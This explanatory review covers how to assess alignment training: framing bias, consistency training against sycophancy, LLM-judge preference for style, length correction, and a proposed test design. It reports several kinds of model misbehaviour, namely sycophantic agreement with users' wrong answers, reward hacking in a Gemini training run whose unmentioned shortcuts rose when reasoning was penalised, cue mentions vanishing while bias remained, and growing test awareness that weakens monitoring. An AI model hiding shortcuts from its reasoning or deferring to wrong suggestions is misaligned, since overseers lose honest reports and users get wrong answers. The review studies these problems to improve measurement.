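On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, eight tuned models were on average twice as biased with negative wordings as with positive ones. For questions about disability, the bias score of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 was 10.6 with positive wordings and 45.8 with negative ones. On another test, positive wordings led to more harmful responses than negative ones in all eight models. Existing prompts against bias lowered the average score but often left the gap between positive and negative wordings.

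The DeFrame method needs no training. The model answers a question, considers the opposite wording, writes guidelines for a fair answer and revises its reply. On BBQ, this reduced framing disparity by 92% and overall bias by 93%, but each answer takes several extra steps.

BBQ is a favourable test for such a method because Lim and colleagues used questions that lack the information needed to answer them, so "Unknown" was always correct. A model that became more cautious about everything would score well on both measures. But the clinic's question about the cough has a definite answer in the note, so answering "unknown" would be a new error.

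### Steering towards stable values

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) intervened inside the network and rewrote moral, medical, legal and family dilemmas to emphasise certain values, the short or long term, or vivid detail. The rewrites changed 28.6% of decisions on average. Ordinary paraphrases changed about 18%, so much of that instability did not come from the intended framing, and vivid detail changed no more decisions than paraphrasing did. Some rewrites may also have changed the facts. In one, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a reader could fairly judge those two posts differently.

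Existing prompts and steering methods made the models more sensitive to framing. The researchers' own method, VALIGN, gives the model a fixed statement of values and shifts its activations towards decisions that fit them. It then removes directions in the activations that respond to time and vividness. If $u$ is such a direction, with length 1, removing it from an activation $h$ gives

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

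After this step, $h'$ does not vary along $u$, so a change in vividness that acted only through $u$ could no longer affect the decision. With VALIGN, decisions changed less often under all three kinds of framing. Because it removes directions found with particular framings, success on those framings does not show that it would work on others. It also requires access to a model's internal activations, which users of closed models don't have.

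### Training on loaded and neutral prompts

As an early training remedy, Wei and colleagues (2023) proposed synthetic data in which a user's opinion is unrelated to whether a claim is true, so that agreeing with the user no longer lowers the loss. Irpan, Turner and colleagues point out in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) that this method needs questions with known answers and does not enforce consistency on questions the model gets wrong.

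Consistency training takes its target from the model itself. The model first answers a neutral question, such as "What is 2 + 2?" with two options. Training then makes that same answer more probable when the prompt adds "I like answer A, but what do you think?" If $y$ is the answer to the neutral prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{loaded}})$$

This is the ordinary supervised loss, but its target comes from a different wording, which supplies the missing comparison. A variant trains the activations to match instead of the answer. Irpan and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested both variants by adding a wrong suggestion to questions from MMLU, the set of exam questions. These are the percentages of cases in which the models did not follow the suggestion:

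| Model | Before | Matching answers | Matching activations | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 |

Matching answers helped every model. Accuracy on the plain questions stayed about the same or rose slightly, except in Gemini, where it fell by about one point. Gemini also gained little, but it had less room to improve. DPO used the answer to the neutral prompt as the preferred response and the answer to the loaded prompt as the rejected one. It worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini more sycophantic. This may be because Gemini usually answered both prompts correctly, so DPO often penalised a good answer.

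The source of the training answers also mattered. Gemini's accuracy on plain questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on older answers from GPT-3.5, and it followed wrong suggestions more often than before.

### Do the gains carry over to new framings?

Irpan and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of cue, a user's suggested answer, so their results show only that the gains carry over to new questions. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had already trained GPT-3.5 only on suggested answers and tested it on eight other kinds of cue. The figures show how many percentage points more often the model gave the biased answer when the cue was present. The control model was trained only on neutral prompts and its own answers to them.

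| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight new cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

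The bias fell by 86% for the trained cue and by 37% on average for the new ones, though the control, which used no loaded prompts, also reduced it by 12%. The training barely helped against a persuasive wrong argument and did nothing to reduce bias from the order of options, where there is no extra text to ignore. When the training prompts used a single phrasing of the suggestion instead of many paraphrases, the average reduction for new cues was only 20%.

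A later test in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) had less encouraging results. The researchers trained two models to resist arguments for wrong answers, then tested them on much harder questions with five other cues. The average bias from these cues fell for Llama-3.1-8B but not for GPT-OSS-20B, which became worse at abandoning a wrong answer that the researchers had placed in its earlier turn.

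The training also made both models less likely to mention the cue when it still changed their answer. The neutral answers used as targets never mention a cue, so training the models to copy them penalises any reference to it. Someone reading a model's reasoning would therefore see fewer signs of bias even where the bias remained.

To avoid this, Imran and colleagues rewarded only the rate at which a model gives the biased answer. Let $p$ be that rate with the cue and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the rate without it. A response with $T = 1$ if it gives the biased answer, and 0 otherwise, earns the reward

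$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

If the model gives the biased answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, a biased response earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21 and any other response earns +0.14. The reward doesn't depend directly on the rest of the text, so the model can mention the cue without a penalty. This method reduced the average bias from new cues in both models. It also largely preserved their mentions of the cue, except for the trained cue in GPT-OSS-20B. It needed 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for the standard method, but it also needed 128 sampled answers to each version of each question.

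Consistency training can also spread a fault from one wording to others, since a model that blames lisinopril under every wording is still consistent. Africa and Mani applied seven consistency methods to models they had trained to confirm users' arithmetic, and only 25% of 174 runs reduced sycophancy. Matching activations raised it by an average of 18.8 points and matching answers by 10, though the results for matching answers varied so much that chance could explain the increase. These models often gave sycophantic answers even to the neutral prompts, whereas Irpan and colleagues' models usually answered those well.

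The effect of consistency training depended heavily on the starting model. When Africa and Mani started from the base versions of Llama 3.1, the training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points, but it had almost no net effect when they started from the released assistants. They credit RLHF with this protection, although the assistants had also been through supervised tuning. In this respect ordinary tuning helped, much as it helped Yang and colleagues' models defend correct answers.

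## How should an alignment method be assessed if tone can improve alone?

A fair assessment measures tone, format validity and framing separately, because an overall preference score can rise when only the tone has improved. In the usual test of a new method, a judge compares answers from the new model and an older one, and the score is the new model's share of wins. Researchers often use an LLM judge because human judges are slow and expensive.

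Suppose a judge's score for an answer is the sum of a part for content and a part for style. If $\Delta c$ and $\Delta s$ are the new model's leads on each part, the Bradley–Terry model gives its chance of winning as

$$P(\text{new beats old}) = \sigma(\Delta c + \Delta s)$$

If training raises the style part by 0.85 and leaves the content unchanged, the new model wins 70% of comparisons. If the style part rises by the same amount but the content gets worse by 0.3, the new model still wins 63%. A model with the old style and a content improvement of 0.55 would also win 63%, so a developer can't tell from the win rate which of these two models they have built.

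Human judges can be misled in the same way, as crowd workers were when they gave high ratings to models that Gudibande and colleagues trained to imitate ChatGPT.

### What do LLM judges reward?

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions. An LLM judge compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. The researchers also asked the judge for a separate verdict on each of five qualities. They then measured how closely each quality followed the overall score from model to model, averaging over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic:

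| Quality | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The figure for style doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts. A judge that rates an answer highly overall may also rate its style too highly. The models ranged from one with 125 million parameters to versions of GPT-4, and across such a range, stronger models tend to do better at most things.

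An experiment with altered answers gives more direct evidence. The researchers took the answers of their top-scoring model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that had ranked above GPT-4, and changed one property at a time:

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

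The researchers introduced the factual errors themselves, for example by changing a claim that something always holds to a claim that it never does. GPT-4o-mini made the other changes and was told not to alter the factual claims. It was also the judge in this experiment.

Some of these penalties are reasonable. The sarcastic answers were meant to be obnoxious, and heavy shortening may have removed useful explanation. But reversing an important fact can make an answer worthless, and it lowered the score only about a fifth as much as brevity did. GPT-4o-mini may have missed many of the errors rather than excused them, but the result is the same for someone relying on the score.

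Feuer and colleagues also compared models before and after DPO. They used three sets of supervised training data and scored the models on 19 existing tests with known answers:

| Supervised data | Judge score | Instruction following | Safety | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 25.5 → 24.5 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 23.6 → 21.8 |
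| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 23.2 → 21.4 |

The judge score rose by half in one case and more than doubled in the other two. Instruction following changed by no more than two points, within its margin of error of about 3.5 points, and world knowledge fell in all three cases. The Magpie model became safer by five points, so higher judge scores sometimes came with a real improvement elsewhere.

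Judge scores could also mislead someone choosing training data. Before DPO, the Magpie model's judge score was four times that of the Tulu model, but the Tulu model did better on all three of the other measures.

These results come from a single judge benchmark, mostly small models, and judges released in 2023 and 2024. Feuer and colleagues warn against assuming that every such benchmark has the same biases. Their alternative also has a weakness. It uses world knowledge as a measure of honesty, but a model can know the truth and still mislead people.

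### Correcting for length and layout

Length is the easiest part of style to measure. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested how much length affects scores on AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions. They told a version of GPT-4 to be either concise or detailed and compared these answers with its standard ones. The concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons, and the detailed answers won 64.3%.

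To correct for this, they fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts. For a model $m$, a baseline model $b$ and an instruction $x$, it predicts the model's chance of winning as

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms represent each model's general quality. In the second part, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $\phi$ is how strongly length influences the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length matters less. The last part allows for the difficulty of the instruction. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length part to zero and recalculated the win rate, as if both answers had been equally long.

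In an invented example, $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is −0.4, $\phi$ is 1 and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring differences between instructions, the model's predicted win rate is 59% with the length term and 40% without it.

For GPT-4, the correction narrowed the range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It narrowed Claude 2.1's range less, from 9.2–24.4% to 18.2–30.3%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved a small Llama model's corrected score from 23% to 29% just by asking for different lengths. Some of the remaining effect of length may be legitimate, because a longer answer can contain more useful information.

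The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote for one of two anonymous answers. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though chance could explain the increase (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the website's users may also favour surface features. Chatbot Arena's leaderboards have a similar correction called style control, which adds headings, lists and bold text to a regression on people's votes.

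Such a regression removes only the effects of features that someone has thought to measure. It would miss the preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found among Chatbot Arena's users, since agreement can be as short as "yes". It also would not help a judge notice a mistake as small as Fetanat's extra bracket.

Controlling for length can also hide real losses. Llama-3.1-8B's answers lost content when it had to avoid commas, and a score that estimates how short answers would have rated at full length would omit part of that loss.

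### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Training can also improve a measurement of misconduct without reducing the misconduct. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run with a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

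According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. But signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

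If $h$ is the number of shortcuts and $m$ the share that the reasoning mentions, someone who reads only the reasoning can count

$$\text{visible shortcuts} = h \times m$$

This number can fall because the model takes fewer shortcuts or because it mentions fewer of them. Suppose the 26% rise in suspicious features means 26% more shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned 89 and left 11 unmentioned. By the end it would take 126, mentioning 80 and leaving 46 unmentioned. Its reasoning would look slightly more honest even though unmentioned shortcuts had quadrupled.

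In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from the penalty's input, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty had caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although the run was small and not part of any production model.

A polite, thorough manner often accompanies a good answer, so a preference score can rise when training improves only the tone. Similarly, models often talk openly about a shortcut when they take one, but training can remove the talk without removing the shortcut. Once training has put pressure on a sign like these, it is weaker evidence of the underlying property, so an assessment needs at least one measure that played no part in training. For shortcuts, that could be a check of the solutions themselves.

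Models now also often suspect that they are being tested, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a finding that cheema discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

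### An assessment design

A good comparison uses two checkpoints that differ by a single training stage. A third model should start from the earlier checkpoint and receive an equal amount of ordinary training, because extra training can change results by itself, as it did for Chua and colleagues' control model. Repeating each run with several random seeds shows how much the results vary when the method stays the same.

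A program should then check every output that has to follow a format and record syntax errors, schema errors and wrong values separately. Constrained decoding should be off during this check, since masking invalid tokens can hide what the model has learned. The program needs to check values because a model can satisfy the rules without doing the task, as Tülu did when its training rewarded only the constraints.

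To measure framing, the assessor writes several wordings of each question that leave the facts the same. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly under wording $j$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ questions, two useful measures are

$$\text{worst case} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j a_{ij}, \qquad \text{spread} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\max_j a_{ij} - \min_j a_{ij}\big)$$

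Average accuracy can hide a model's worst case and its spread. The worst case is the share of questions the model gets right under every wording, and the spread is the share it gets right under some wordings but not others.

The assessor should test every model with the same number of wordings, because the worst-case score falls as that number grows, even if wording has no effect. The assessor should also send one wording that many times to measure how much scores vary by chance.

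Results for leading questions and false premises should be reported separately, because a model can be stable under neutral paraphrases and still follow a suggestion. The test should also include questions with true premises. Otherwise, a model that objects to everything would get a perfect score.

The assessor should give all models the same prompts and compare their answers to each one. Any LLM judge should see both answers to a prompt together, since judges that score answers one at a time can miss lost content. The assessor can test the judge as Feuer and colleagues did, by changing a fact in some answers and the tone in others. If a factual error barely lowers the score, the score is mainly useful as a measure of style.

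Finally, the assessment must include some kinds of constraint and framing that were absent from training. New examples of familiar kinds aren't enough. Tülu's preference training helped less with unfamiliar rules, and Anthropic's training on dilemmas like those in its tests did not carry over to separate audits.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has a model that reads clinical notes and trains it further with two methods, A and B, starting from the same checkpoint each time. The test uses 300 new notes, each with dates that rule out the drug a doctor might suspect of causing the patient's symptom. For each note, both models produce one record under a familiar schema and another under a schema with kinds of rules that were not in training. They also answer a question about the symptom's cause in four neutral wordings, and one leading question that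 names the drug.

| Measure | Starting model | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the starting model, LLM judge | – | 68% | 53% |
| Valid records, familiar schema | 80% | 83% | 94% |
| Valid records, new kinds of rule | 62% | 61% | 74% |
| Blames the drug, neutral wordings | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Blames the drug, leading question | 45% | 47% | 20% |
| Framing gap, in points | 35 | 38 | 12 |
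| Correct under all four neutral wordings | 79% | 82% | 87% |
| Mixed results across neutral wordings | 15% | 13% | 8% |

Anyone who looked only at the judge's verdicts would choose method A. Its answers may well be more pleasant to read, but the model would agree about as often as before with a doctor who names the wrong drug. Method B barely changes the judge's preference, but it makes far more records usable and cuts the framing gap by about two thirds.

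Method A also seems to improve validity from 80% to 83%. If each model had answered a separate, independent set of 300 prompts, the standard error of that difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{300} + \frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{300}} \approx 0.032$$

or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly −3 to +9 points, so the test can't show whether method A helped. It would take about 1,300 prompts per model for a 3-point gain to equal two standard errors. Method B's gain of 14 points is more than five standard errors even with 300 prompts.

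Using the same prompts for both models can reduce this uncertainty. Suppose method A fixes $f$ records that were invalid and breaks $g$ that were valid. The standard error is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{f + g - \frac{(f-g)^2}{n}}$$

If the method fixes 15 records and breaks 6, the gain is still 3 points but the standard error is only 1.5 points. An exact test would still give a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time if the method had no effect. If the two models' failures were unrelated, about 50 records would improve and 41 would get worse, and the standard error would still be 3.2 points. Pairing helps most when both models fail on mostly the same prompts.

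### Objections

The most practical objection is cost. The example needs 2,100 replies from each model, before any repeats, and specialists must confirm that the different wordings keep the facts the same. Outsiders also can't get matched checkpoints from developers of closed models. But a program can check the records cheaply, the approved wordings can be reused for many models, and developers already have the checkpoints they would need.

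Where money is short, more notes are usually a better purchase than more wordings, because replies about the same note tend to succeed or fail together. If $k$ replies to each of $n$ notes have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is about as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent replies. With 300 notes, four wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 replies are worth about 480. Treating them as 1,200 independent results would make the averages look more certain than they are. A few wordings are still necessary, because a test with only one can't detect a framing effect at all.

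Critics can also object that the test prompts are unrealistic. Few users would tell a model to "avoid using any number of words other than" ten, and a method that handles such a sentence badly may be fine in practice. Assessors can reduce this problem by taking wordings from real requests, with permission, and weighting the average by how often each kind of wording occurs. They should still report the worst case where a single failure would have serious consequences. A doctor is quite likely to ask a leading question, and software may send the same awkwardly worded prompt thousands of times a day.

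The last objection is that people value tone. A rude assistant can drive away a frightened patient, and a clear layout can make a correct answer easier to use, so it would be a mistake to treat all style as bias. Tone should have its own score, preferably from the people who will use the system. If method A's users want warmer conversation and never need output that software can parse, A may be the better choice for them. A developer who claims that A also made the model more accurate or harder to mislead would need evidence from the other rows.
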